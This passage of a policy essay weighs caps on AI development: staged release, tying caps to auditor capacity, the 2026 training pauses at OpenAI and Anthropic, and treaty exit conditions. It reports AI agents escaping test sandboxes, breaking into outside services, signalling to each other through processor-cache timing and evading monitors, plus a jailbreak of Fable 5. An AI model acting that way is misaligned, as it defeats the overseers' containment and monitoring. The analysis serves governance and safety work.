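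An annual limit on new vehicles doesn't limit how many are on the road. A manufacturer that keeps renewing its exemption could add 2,500 a year while keeping all the earlier ones in service. The limit also depends on how a vehicle is built rather than how dangerous it is. Waymo's driverless taxis keep their steering wheels and meet the standards, so the company can run as many as its state permits allow. A cap on AI could have similar flaws. For example, a monthly limit on a company's new customers wouldn't restrict an existing customer, who might run thousands of agents.

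AI companies often ration use for reasons other than safety. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it included the model in subscriptions for two weeks and planned to charge extra after that until it had enough computing capacity. The plan set a condition for relaxing the limit, but that condition depended on adding servers, which doesn't make a model safer.

### Taking access back

California limited how many cars Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, could have in service. On 10 August 2023 the state's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The next day the Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its active fleet until the department finished its investigation and the company made corrections. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and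 150 at night. In October, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the department suspended the company's driverless permits.

The department could start with half the fleet because it could request a specific number. Anthropic had no partial option when the US government ordered it, on the evening of June 12, 2026, to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone, including the defenders it had spent two months equipping.

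The US government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws, and that a narrow bypass didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often. On 30 June, the government lifted its order to suspend access.

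Regardless of who was right about the danger, nobody had agreed beforehand on what would justify returning to an earlier stage. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, grading each jailbreak on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A developer and a regulator could use these grades to decide in advance which jailbreaks require only a patch, which require limiting access to vetted users again, and which require a full shutdown. The developer would also have to verify enough about its users to be able to limit access to vetted ones.

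A government can also require a narrow first stage, which disrupts fewer people than a recall. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### What staging cannot do

The first users are usually the ones a company trusts most, so they are the least likely to misuse the system. Anthropic could learn from Project Glasswing how well Mythos Preview helps defenders, but it had to hire testers and offer bounties to learn how attackers would behave.

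A small first stage also misses rare accidents. If the chance of an accident in each session is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent sessions is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 10,000 sessions without an accident, the rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 accidents a day at a million sessions a day. This may be acceptable for minor errors, which the developer will notice and can correct, but a first stage without accidents gives very little reassurance about catastrophes.

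Staged release starts too late to address some dangers. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before it announced the restricted release, and the July break-in by OpenAI's agents happened during a test. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can take harmful actions without permission during internal development as well as after release. Internal deployment needs stages too, with a check before staff first give a new model access to important systems. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research is a small example.

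A narrow stage becomes less useful as rivals develop similar models. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. OpenAI gave Astra its "critical" rating less than five months after Mythos Preview's restricted release. The open-source software that Anthropic had scanned by late May contained an estimated 3,900 serious flaws, and maintainers had repaired 75 of them. They would have to repair about 640 a month to finish the rest in 6 months, or about 320 a month to finish in 12, even if Anthropic found no more. Users would then have to install the repairs.

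Anthropic also thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced defensive tools, but its programme had about 200 members in June. A developer with a lead of less than a year can't protect all of them in that time. It can start with the software that most people depend on, and spend more of its money on the maintainers who have to do the repairs.

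## Tying a cap to a plan for expanding the capacity that is short

Project Glasswing gave software maintainers a head start, but some of them didn't have enough staff to use it. Any temporary cap can fail in the same way. A government could hold back AI development for two years and end up with no more auditors than it started with.

The obvious remedy is to tie the cap to a plan for training auditors or expanding whatever else is short. A law can do this loosely, by setting the cap and funding auditor training in the same act, or tightly, by letting the cap rise only as auditors complete more assessments. The loose version is hard to object to. The tight version gives many people a reason to influence the number of completed assessments, and some will try.

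### An example with auditors

Suppose that auditors can complete 6 assessments of frontier models a year, that developers want 18, and that audit capacity doubles every nine months. (All of these numbers are invented.) If developers go on wanting 18, capacity has to triple, which takes

9 × log₂(18 / 6) ≈ 14 months.

Developers will probably want more assessments as they build more models. If demand doubles every twelve months, auditors catch up only because their capacity doubles slightly faster, and the gap closes after

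log₂(18 / 6) / (1/9 − 1/12) ≈ 57 months.

Even 57 months is optimistic, because auditors would by then be completing 486 assessments a year, 81 times as many as at the start, and few professions could grow at that rate for nearly five years. The estimate also depends heavily on the growth rate. The gap would close in 19 months if audit capacity doubled every six months, in 95 months if it doubled every ten, and never if it doubled every twelve.

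Now suppose that a cap holds demand at 9 assessments a year. Auditors reach that level after

9 × log₂(9 / 6) ≈ 5 months.

The cap hasn't added any auditors, though, so after five months auditors can still do only 9 assessments a year. If the government abolished the cap then, developers would want about 24. The government can instead raise the cap as capacity grows, to 12 after nine months and to 18 after 14 months.

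The cap keeps the backlog small. With demand at 18 and no cap, about eight models would be waiting for an assessment when capacity caught up after 14 months. With a cap of 9, the backlog after five months would be less than one assessment. A cap of 6 would prevent any backlog.

A plan to train auditors faster matters at least as much as the cap. If demand for audits doubles every year, cutting the doubling time of audit capacity from nine months to six closes the gap between capacity and demand 38 months sooner. A government that sets a strict cap but spends nothing on auditors therefore neglects the cheaper of the two measures.

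### Why tie the two together

The simplest argument for tying a cap to a plan is that people may otherwise waste the time the cap gains. Amodei acknowledged this risk in his September essay, writing that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". The 2023 pause letter listed much work to do during its six months, but it did not assign the work to anyone or provide money for it.

A cap without a plan is also hard to end. If nobody has said how many auditors would be enough, anyone who wants to keep the cap can say more are needed. The cap is harder to justify too, because a limit that nobody is working to end is effectively permanent, and the government should defend it as a permanent limit.

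Tying a cap to such a plan can also give developers a reason to help expand capacity. A company that wants to train a larger model otherwise has no particular reason to care how many auditors there are. If that number determines when it can start training, it has a reason to help pay for more auditors, lend the regulator equipment, or make its models easier to assess.

Finally, a plan helps people notice problems early. If the plan calls for auditors to have the capacity for 9 assessments a year by the end of the fifth month, and they can do only 7, the government has time to respond. With only an end date, the government might not discover the shortfall until the week before the cap expires.

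### How the link can go wrong

Once the cap depends on a measure of capacity, people will try to inflate that measure. If an audit agency halves the time it spends on each assessment, its measured capacity doubles and the cap goes up, even though nobody understands the models any better. thezvi expects companies to game the risk reports in Amodei's plan, and asks who would audit those reports and decide whether they are good enough.

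Another danger is that whoever controls the capacity also controls when the cap is lifted. Legislators who want a permanent ban could refuse to fund the audit agency. Established audit firms could make it hard for new ones to qualify in order to keep their own fees high, and a leading developer could hire auditors away to hold back its rivals. A developer that controls the capacity itself might instead declare the shortage over when it wants to resume training.

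The objection I find hardest to answer is that nobody can say when researchers will know how to align a superintelligent AI. A government can estimate how long it takes to train an auditor, but it has no doubling time for alignment science to put into the formula. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's view that this knowledge is more than a year or two away, even with AI helping the research. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown.

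OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and would raise the limits as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques increases. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can monitor the model. This ties the cap closely to the capacity to make models safe, but the proposal has no budget or timetable for the safety work. OpenAI also concedes that interpreting the standards will take some judgement.

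Lifland would rather limit the compute that companies use for AI research than block models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities. He expects that blocking models will unavoidably involve contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is immature. A compute limit avoids those calls while it is in force, but somebody still has to decide when to raise it, which takes the same judgement.

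Amodei believes AI can be built safely, but he sets his own open-ended condition, writing that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". thezvi complains that the essay doesn't explain why Amodei holds this belief or how he would find out that he was wrong.

A government or company can still plan for alignment, but it can schedule only the inputs, such as researchers, compute, and access to strong models, not the discovery itself. It should therefore commit to those inputs and to dates on which independent experts will review the results, and admit that it doesn't know how many reviews there will be.

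The plan should also cover what to do if the discovery never comes. Lifland does this for a different capacity, an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down. One can disagree with every step, but his pause can't continue for years simply because nobody planned for the talks to fail.

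### What a credible plan contains

A plan needs a measure, a budget, an owner, a date and a consequence for missing it. For the invented shortage of auditors, it might look like this:

- **Measure:** the number of assessments completed in a year. A second team repeats part of a random sample, and assessments that fail this check don't count.
- **Budget:** enough to train and pay the extra auditors. If each assessment takes five auditors a year, going from 6 to 18 takes 60 more people. At $300,000 each, that is $18 million a year.
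- **Owner:** one named official who can hire, license outside firms and spend the money. Somebody else decides on the cap, so that the official can't keep it in place by working slowly.
- **Date:** 9 assessments a year after five months, 12 after nine months and 18 after 14 months.
- **Consequence:** if the agency misses a date for lack of money, a levy on developers goes up automatically. If it misses one because it can't hire enough people, it must license outside auditors.

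The consequence of missing a target is the easiest part of the plan to get wrong. Lifting the cap would let developers gain from the failure while the danger that justified the cap remained, and doing nothing would let opponents of AI gain from it. It is better to penalize the people who were supposed to expand the capacity and keep the cap in place until they have done so.

Funding is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Anthropic alone raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026. Skilled auditors are scarcer, which is a reason to start training them before a cap begins.

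### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026 two companies held back their own work so they could build up security and monitoring, which gives some evidence about how such pauses go.

| Pause | What stopped | What the company built meanwhile | What reopened the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July break-in | Training by reinforcement on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run until 28 August | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | OpenAI had put new safety and security requirements in place |
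| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models; riskier training environments, for several weeks | Real-time monitoring and stronger isolation | New safeguards, with some environments still on hold in September |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | The same kind of training, and internal use, of its frontier models | Repairs to flaws that its own agents found, and better monitoring and shutdown systems | OpenAI had finished testing and repairs |
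| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model, until January at the earliest | Isolated computing clusters and repairs to internal software | Anthropic will decide in January whether it is satisfied |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The model often runs code or uses other software during this training, so it may find a way out of its test environment. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and four other services in July.

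According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company next stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each job to decide whether it could resume. OpenAI separated risky jobs from the internet and from each other, so that a single breach shouldn't be enough for a model to get out. It moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first, which is a sensible answer to the objection that a pause stops the research needed to end it.

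OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which had previously covered only some training runs that used tools. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored. At that rate, 1,000 chips running monitors can cover 5,000 chips running models, so OpenAI can buy monitoring capacity along with its other chips.

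The human part of the system can't grow as quickly. When the monitors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This ties a cap closely to staff capacity on a small scale, because if OpenAI runs more agents than its staff can check, work should stop until they catch up. However, the cap only works if staff actually pause the activity, and they work for the company that loses money when they do.

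On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run it had been holding back, on the grounds that the new requirements were in place. It kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. Twenty-three days later, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

The escape shows a weakness in reopening once safeguards are in place, because a company can install every safeguard on its list and still leave a way to escape. A better test is whether a model can still get out. The escape doesn't prove that OpenAI restarted too early, since the model that escaped may have had nothing to do with the restarted run.

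OpenAI used something closer to that measure in September, when it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account, in which agents escaped their test environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate with each other across the barriers. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains one method, in which an agent could send a message by altering data in a processor's cache, a small and fast memory, and another could read it from how long the data took to load.

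OpenAI repaired the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October, ending the September pause after 11 days. It now trains frontier models without internet access, using stored copies of web pages. Engadget reports that this new cap will last until improved safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that the company didn't describe the improvements. OpenAI has given no measure or date for lifting the cap.

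The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported finding several new vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI also reported that its own tests found no easy route to the internet that would have escaped its monitors. This is encouraging if true, but no one outside OpenAI has confirmed it.

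One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on. Brotli's maintainers had fixed the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. OpenAI could pause its own training, but it depended on outside maintainers to release the update. A plan for better security at AI companies probably has to include money for some of those maintainers too.

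### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's summer pause followed three incidents, disclosed in July, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without their cyber safeguards for evaluation, and that an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 during one of the institute's own tests.

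When Anthropic paused some AI training, it also moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Product teams stopped developing new features, and some pretraining researchers took on security work. Each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria before its members could return to their old jobs.

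Tying the engineers' return to the completion of the security work is the best design feature in any of the four pauses. A product manager who wants the engineers back has a reason to want the security work finished, so the link creates pressure to expand the capacity rather than just wait. It could also create pressure to declare the work finished too soon. Whether it did depends on how strict the criteria were and who decided they had been met, and Axios doesn't describe either.

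By 1 September most of the reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring tools, so the remaining shortage was of reviewers' time and monitoring software. Axios also reports that METR would carry out an independent review.

No incident forced the pretraining delay that Amodei announced on 30 November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic moved pretraining from November to January to improve security and alignment. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then.

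UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) lists what Anthropic is doing in the meantime. Dozens of engineers who had been making models more capable have moved to security, monitoring and similar work, and more than 100 other employees are making the same move. The company trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make theft harder. It has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay.

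Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. In the same modelling, the company's 14-day wait before using new models for AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, if the company kept to it throughout AI's takeoff. The shorter wait is therefore probably more effective at slowing AI progress, because it applies to every new model.

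Both men could be right about the six weeks, because a company can lose valuable time to its competitors while the world gains hardly any. The delay could still be worthwhile for what Anthropic builds during it. A hundred engineers working on security for six weeks would put in more than eleven years of work before the next model exists. To judge the pause, one would want to know how much harder it has become to steal the model's weights. The count of 18,000 repairs doesn't measure that, since many of the flaws may have been trivial.

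*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause had happened. Nobody outside saw the original November date or will see pretraining start, and Anthropic decides for itself when the work is good enough. The post still accepts that the company moved something, because Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. A securities regulator can punish a company for lying about its schedule, even where no AI regulator can.

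Of the five parts of a credible plan, the companies' pauses had owners and large budgets but mostly lacked a public measure. Only Anthropic's November delay came with a date for deciding whether to resume, and even then the company set its own criteria and will judge whether it has met them. Embedded outside evaluators could help if they could see the criteria for resuming beforehand and publish whether the company had met them.

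### A pledge that competition broke

Anthropic had once promised a much stronger link. The if-then commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required it to pause if a model reached certain dangerous capabilities before the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic argued that this would give it an incentive to solve safety problems, because solving them would allow it to train more powerful models.

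For a while the policy worked roughly as intended. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with tighter security and stronger filters. Because these safeguards were ready in time, Anthropic could keep its promise without a long pause.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. According to a summary by Fudan University, the company argues that a laboratory that stops while its competitors continue will fall behind technically and commercially without making the world much safer. Anthropic therefore proposed a pause that would begin only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions, with effective verification.

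The argument is reasonable, but it came at a convenient time for Anthropic. It applied just as well in 2023, when the company made the promise, but since then the safeguards had been getting harder to build and competitors had drawn closer. Tech Trenches had called the conditional version "a pledge that never has to be kept", since some rival will always refuse.

Anthropic nevertheless acted alone when it paused some of its work that summer and delayed its pretraining in November. OpenAI paused twice without waiting for anyone, though it says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Competition evidently doesn't prevent companies from stopping for a few weeks to do a particular job, and stopping may not even hurt them financially. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

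A company that promises to stop for as long as it takes will probably keep that promise only if it can build the missing capacity before its rivals catch up. The auditors in the example need 14 months even when demand is flat, and Amodei puts the gap between American companies at a few months. A company that stopped alone would lose its whole lead and then spend most of a year in second or third place. A cap tied to an expansion plan that takes more than a few months therefore has to bind every leading company, so in practice a government has to impose it.

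Abandoned pledges can still be useful to such a government. If-then commitments were partly meant to test practices that regulators could later require, and that purpose didn't depend on every company keeping its word. Anthropic's policy produced written capability thresholds and several years of experience in applying them. A law could use both and omit the clause about competitors.

### When electricity is short

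Governments have more experience of capping computing when electricity is short. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when the industry was on its way to using about 7% of the country's power. It lifted the moratorium in 2022 but made companies compete for a small amount of new capacity. In 2023 the government chose four of them to build about 80 megawatts in total, adding to the more than 1,400 megawatts Singapore already had.

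To qualify, a new data centre could use at most 1.3 units of power for every unit that reached its computers. An older centre might use 1.6, so the same power supply could support about 23% more computing under the rule. Singapore dealt with the shortage partly by reducing the power needed for a given amount of computing. A similar approach is possible for AI. For example, if developers had to keep records in a standard form, each audit would take less time and the same auditors could do more.

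The moratorium also moved some of the demand across the border to the Malaysian state of Johor, where many operators built instead. This did not harm Singapore's grid. But similar relocation could harm a country that capped AI training because it had too few auditors, since a dangerous model trained next door could still reach it over the internet.

In Ireland, data centres' share of metered electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024. In 2021, the energy regulator told grid companies to consider a new data centre's location, whether it could supply its own power, and whether it could cut its consumption when the grid was under strain. Around Dublin, the grid operator expected to make almost no new connections until 2028. A December 2025 decision required new data centres to provide generation or storage that matches their demand, on site or nearby. Power supply was also the reason for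 the data-centre pause in Texas in August 2026.

The Irish rule ties the cap to new capacity most tightly, because each applicant has to supply the capacity it will use. The shortfall can't widen, however fast demand grows, and nobody has to forecast a doubling time. The grid operator also can't keep a company out indefinitely by being slow to build power stations.

A regulator could copy this for AI by requiring a developer that wants a place above the cap to pay to train the auditors for one more assessment. But an auditor who owes the job to a developer may go easy on that developer's models, a risk that doesn't arise when a company pays for extra grid capacity. The money should therefore go into a common fund, and the regulator should choose which auditors assess which company.

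## Writing the conditions for relaxing a cap

Hiring more auditors helps end a cap sooner only if someone has written down what the auditors must find before the cap can rise. People who propose or run caps often don't write this down. Miotti's draft treaty, Anthropic's release of Fable 5 and OpenAI's ban on internet access during training all lacked a clear test of this kind.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) studies how such agreements should end. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have capped training compute, much as in the MIRI draft, and that a few countries outside the agreement could eventually catch up. No member can switch off another's chips, so a government complies mainly to protect its reputation. Finke calls a condition that ends the whole agreement a termination condition. Raising a cap far enough has the same effect, so he treats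 termination as the extreme case of relaxation.

### What makes a good condition

Finke judges conditions by four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the condition holds when the danger has fallen far enough, and not before, even if some people are trying to satisfy it on paper and others are trying to block it.
- **Verifiability:** everyone can tell whether the condition holds, from evidence that all the members trust.
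- **Preservation of sovereignty:** a government that changes its mind about AI has a lawful way out.
- **Precedent:** similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

Conditions for relaxing a cap usually have to trade accuracy against verifiability. Anyone can check that a date has arrived, but its arrival is no evidence that AI has become safer. Accuracy is also hard to define, because governments may agree to the same cap for different reasons and then disagree about when to lift it. One may fear AI that escapes control, another engineered pandemics, and a third mass unemployment.

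Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, that they expect large economic gains from it, and that the United States is about seven months ahead of China. He ranks sovereignty high because a government that cannot lawfully leave the agreement may break it, and in his scenario little would stop it.

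Verifiability should probably rank higher. If the United States and China can't agree on whether a condition has been met, they will argue about it when the cap is due to rise, and the more impatient country may act on its own interpretation.

### Seven kinds of condition

Finke rates seven ways to end or relax an agreement:

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
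| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Set end date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Right to withdraw after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious incidents involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

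An agreement with no relaxation condition can still end, because international law lets the parties to a treaty dissolve it by unanimous consent. Finke rates the accuracy of this route as medium, since unanimous consent would suggest that the danger had fallen, but the cap could also last long after it had. (He rates the precedent as medium in his table but low in his text.) The closest example in national law is the bill from Casar and Sanders, which Common Dreams describes as a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. A later Congress could repeal it, but the idea of a permanent ban includes no criteria for when to do so.

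A fixed time limit is simple and familiar, but developers know the date, so they can spend the last year preparing to train as soon as the cap ends. Finke thinks the limits might have to cover such preparations, which would make the limits harder to enforce. Everyone with a stake in the renewal also knows when to lobby.

A right to withdraw after extraordinary events protects sovereignty best, but it lets the government that wants to leave judge whether the events are extraordinary. North Korea and the United States still disagree about whether North Korea has lawfully left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

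Requiring an absence of incidents before relaxing a cap makes intuitive sense, because if the AI people still use under the cap caused a lot of harm, it would be foolish to build stronger systems. Finke cites a database that counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. But someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose, and a year with few incidents from capped models is poor evidence about uncapped ones. Finke himself calls the absence of incidents weak evidence, so his medium rating for its accuracy looks generous. His high rating for verifiability also looks generous, because people will argue over whether the AI, its user or its maker caused the harm.

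A global project would replace competing companies with a single international developer, which could slow down without fear of a rival. It would need a degree of cooperation that may be unprecedented, and it could become more powerful than any of its members. If relaxing the cap depends on a particular country joining, that country can keep the cap in place by staying out. The project would still have to decide when to build stronger AI, though that decision would be easier to handle than it is among competing companies.

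Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. It's the only condition that Finke rates as highly accurate, and the hardest to write. He suggests a council of experts, but the agreement's members have to decide what to ask it. They could ask for the probability of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. As printed, Finke's rule would end the agreement if the agreement made extinction substantially *less* likely, which must be the wrong way round. The same mistake would be easy to make in a treaty, and disastrous. Even with the rule corrected, the council might weigh risks differently from the governments it serves, and some governments would refuse to be bound by its estimate.

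The members could instead give the council a list of technical problems, as mathematicians do when they offer prizes for unsolved ones. One could be to prove mathematically that an AI system meets written safety requirements, though many developers consider this out of reach for useful systems. Another could be to explain a model's outputs through a complete account of the concepts inside it. Most researchers who study the insides of models work towards something like this, but nobody has turned it into an agreed test.

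A third condition is resistance to attack. In an experiment that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours in total trying to get harmful answers out of a protected system, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the condition had been only that hired testers fail, the cap would have been raised too early.

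The members could also require every government to publish a plan for coping with advanced AI before relaxing the cap. Publication is easy to check, but governments are often late. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, countries were due to submit new emissions plans by February 2025, but only 57 of 194 had done so by September. A cap that could be relaxed only after every country had submitted its plan would still have been in force.

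Finke's last option is to impose the cap now and write the conditions for relaxing it later. Countries also acted in two stages to protect the ozone layer. They committed themselves to research in the 1985 Vienna Convention, and agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would set the limits first, because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion, and then use research to decide how to lift them. He can't rate this option's accuracy or verifiability, because both depend on the conditions people eventually write.

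He doesn't total his ratings, but they can be added up by counting low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3 and giving the criteria weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in his order. Preparedness then ranks first with 23 points out of 30. The absence of incidents is second with 21, but it would drop to 17 if its accuracy were rated low. The other rated conditions score between 17 and 19. Preparedness ranks first because of its accuracy, and a condition would lose that advantage if people kept rewriting or gaming it.

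### What earlier treaties did

Finke looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them states conditions under which it ends because it has achieved its purpose. They mostly regulate how a country can leave early. The most useful ones for a cap are these:

| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice for leaving | What happened |
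|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Until the end of 1936, then until a member gives notice | Two years | Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended for everyone two years later |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then a vote on extension | Three months | Members made it permanent in 1995 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
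| START, 1991 | 15 years, with extensions of 5 | Six months | Expired in December 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, with an extension of up to 5 | Three months | Extended in 2021, suspended by Russia in 2023, expired in February 2026 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | One year, after the first three | The United States has left twice |

Two entries differ from Finke's account. He says the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires six months' notice, but Article X requires three. He also says Japan ended the Washington treaty after 24 years, but it lasted less than 15 years from its signing.

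The second error affects Finke's argument. He cites the Washington treaty's relative success as a reason to leave out a withdrawal clause when no outsider could catch up. But any of the five members could end that treaty for all five without giving a reason, and Japan did so as early as the text allowed. The treaty is better evidence that a fixed minimum term can hold rivals to a limit for about the length of that term.

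A cap that expires unless the parties renew it can lapse before its replacement is ready, as START did in December 2009. The United States and Russia both wanted a successor, but New START took effect only in February 2011, so for 14 months neither side had a right to inspect the other's missiles. Nuclear arsenals change slowly, and the gap did little harm, but AI developers could train several generations of models in that time.

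The lack of precedent for a purpose-based ending is less discouraging than it looks, because most of these treaties limit weapons that will be just as dangerous in fifty years. Their drafters had no reason to plan for those weapons becoming safe, whereas people who want a temporary cap on AI expect, or at least hope, that AI will become safe.

### Finke's recommendation

Finke combines several of his options. The agreement runs for five years, during which its members set up an organisation to propose relaxation conditions. These conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society, and they need the members' acceptance. If the members can't agree after five years, they can extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member can withdraw after extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

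He wants the members to approve the conditions because the organisation might set them too loosely or too strictly. If unanimity seems unlikely, he would let a chosen group of members decide.

The plan allows time to write a better condition than anyone could write today, and it makes someone responsible for writing it. It is weakest in the fifth year, because extending the agreement takes consent. A government that wants the cap gone only has to reject every proposal until the time runs out. The two-year extension has the same flaw, and Finke doesn't explain what would happen after it. He also doesn't derive the five years from an estimate of how long the safety work will take. Scher and colleagues think that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

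The four-month notice period, by contrast, comes from a calculation. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has just bought enough chips to train at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, and the fastest completed frontier data centre took about four. A member that gives notice when construction starts would therefore be free to train again by the time the other country can. In a study he cites of 86 international agreements, 28% have notice periods of about four months or less.

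This works only if the cap is high. Finke assumes a limit equal to the computing that one big American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. Under the MIRI draft, a thousand H100 chips in an existing building could reach the limit in 12 days, so four months would be far too slow. The member also has to spot the construction on the first day. If it finds out two months late, the newcomer gets a two-month head start.

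A short notice period has a drawback too, because it gives the remaining members little time to persuade the departing one to stay. If the United States gave notice, its companies could spend four months preparing their next training runs, and few other members would want to stay bound. It would be better for the notice period to lengthen if the cap rises to a level that takes longer to reach.

### Whether the MIRI draft has an exit plan

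Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the MIRI draft's restrictions when four things exist:

- an alignment field that has been solving problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a global development project that proceeds with caution

Governments might also want progress on unemployment or the concentration of power. The draft's authors leave the details open.

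Some safety researchers complain that this is not an exit plan. They would prefer a controlled takeoff, in which governments let AI advance slowly under strict supervision and use each generation of models to help with safety research. Defenders of the draft answer that it creates a governing body, which can approve stronger systems once developers produce credible safety cases. They argue that the decision should be left to this body because its members will know much more than anyone does now. The critics reply that approving stronger systems one at a time is also a controlled takeoff, only later. Some of them have also run war games in which such agreements often broke down, so the exit might never happen.

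The defenders are right that nobody can write the final test today, and Finke's plan assumes the same. But a body that *may* approve stronger systems can also do nothing, and either the United States or China can block changes to the limits. Finke's plan at least sets a date by which the members must consider whether to relax them.

The critics' better point is that the exit depends on alignment research, and under the draft, researchers would spend years on models too weak to show some of the problems they need to solve. Good results with those models might not carry over to stronger ones. Scher and colleagues answer that using stronger AI to speed up alignment research is itself a gamble, because early systems may be neither aligned nor controllable. A partial remedy would be to let the governing body approve a larger training run for a particular safety experiment, after independent researchers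 confirm that a smaller run would not be enough.

### Stopping only when a test fails

Another way to reduce the risk of a permanent cap is to impose one only after somebody finds a danger. Alaga and Schuett worked this out in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

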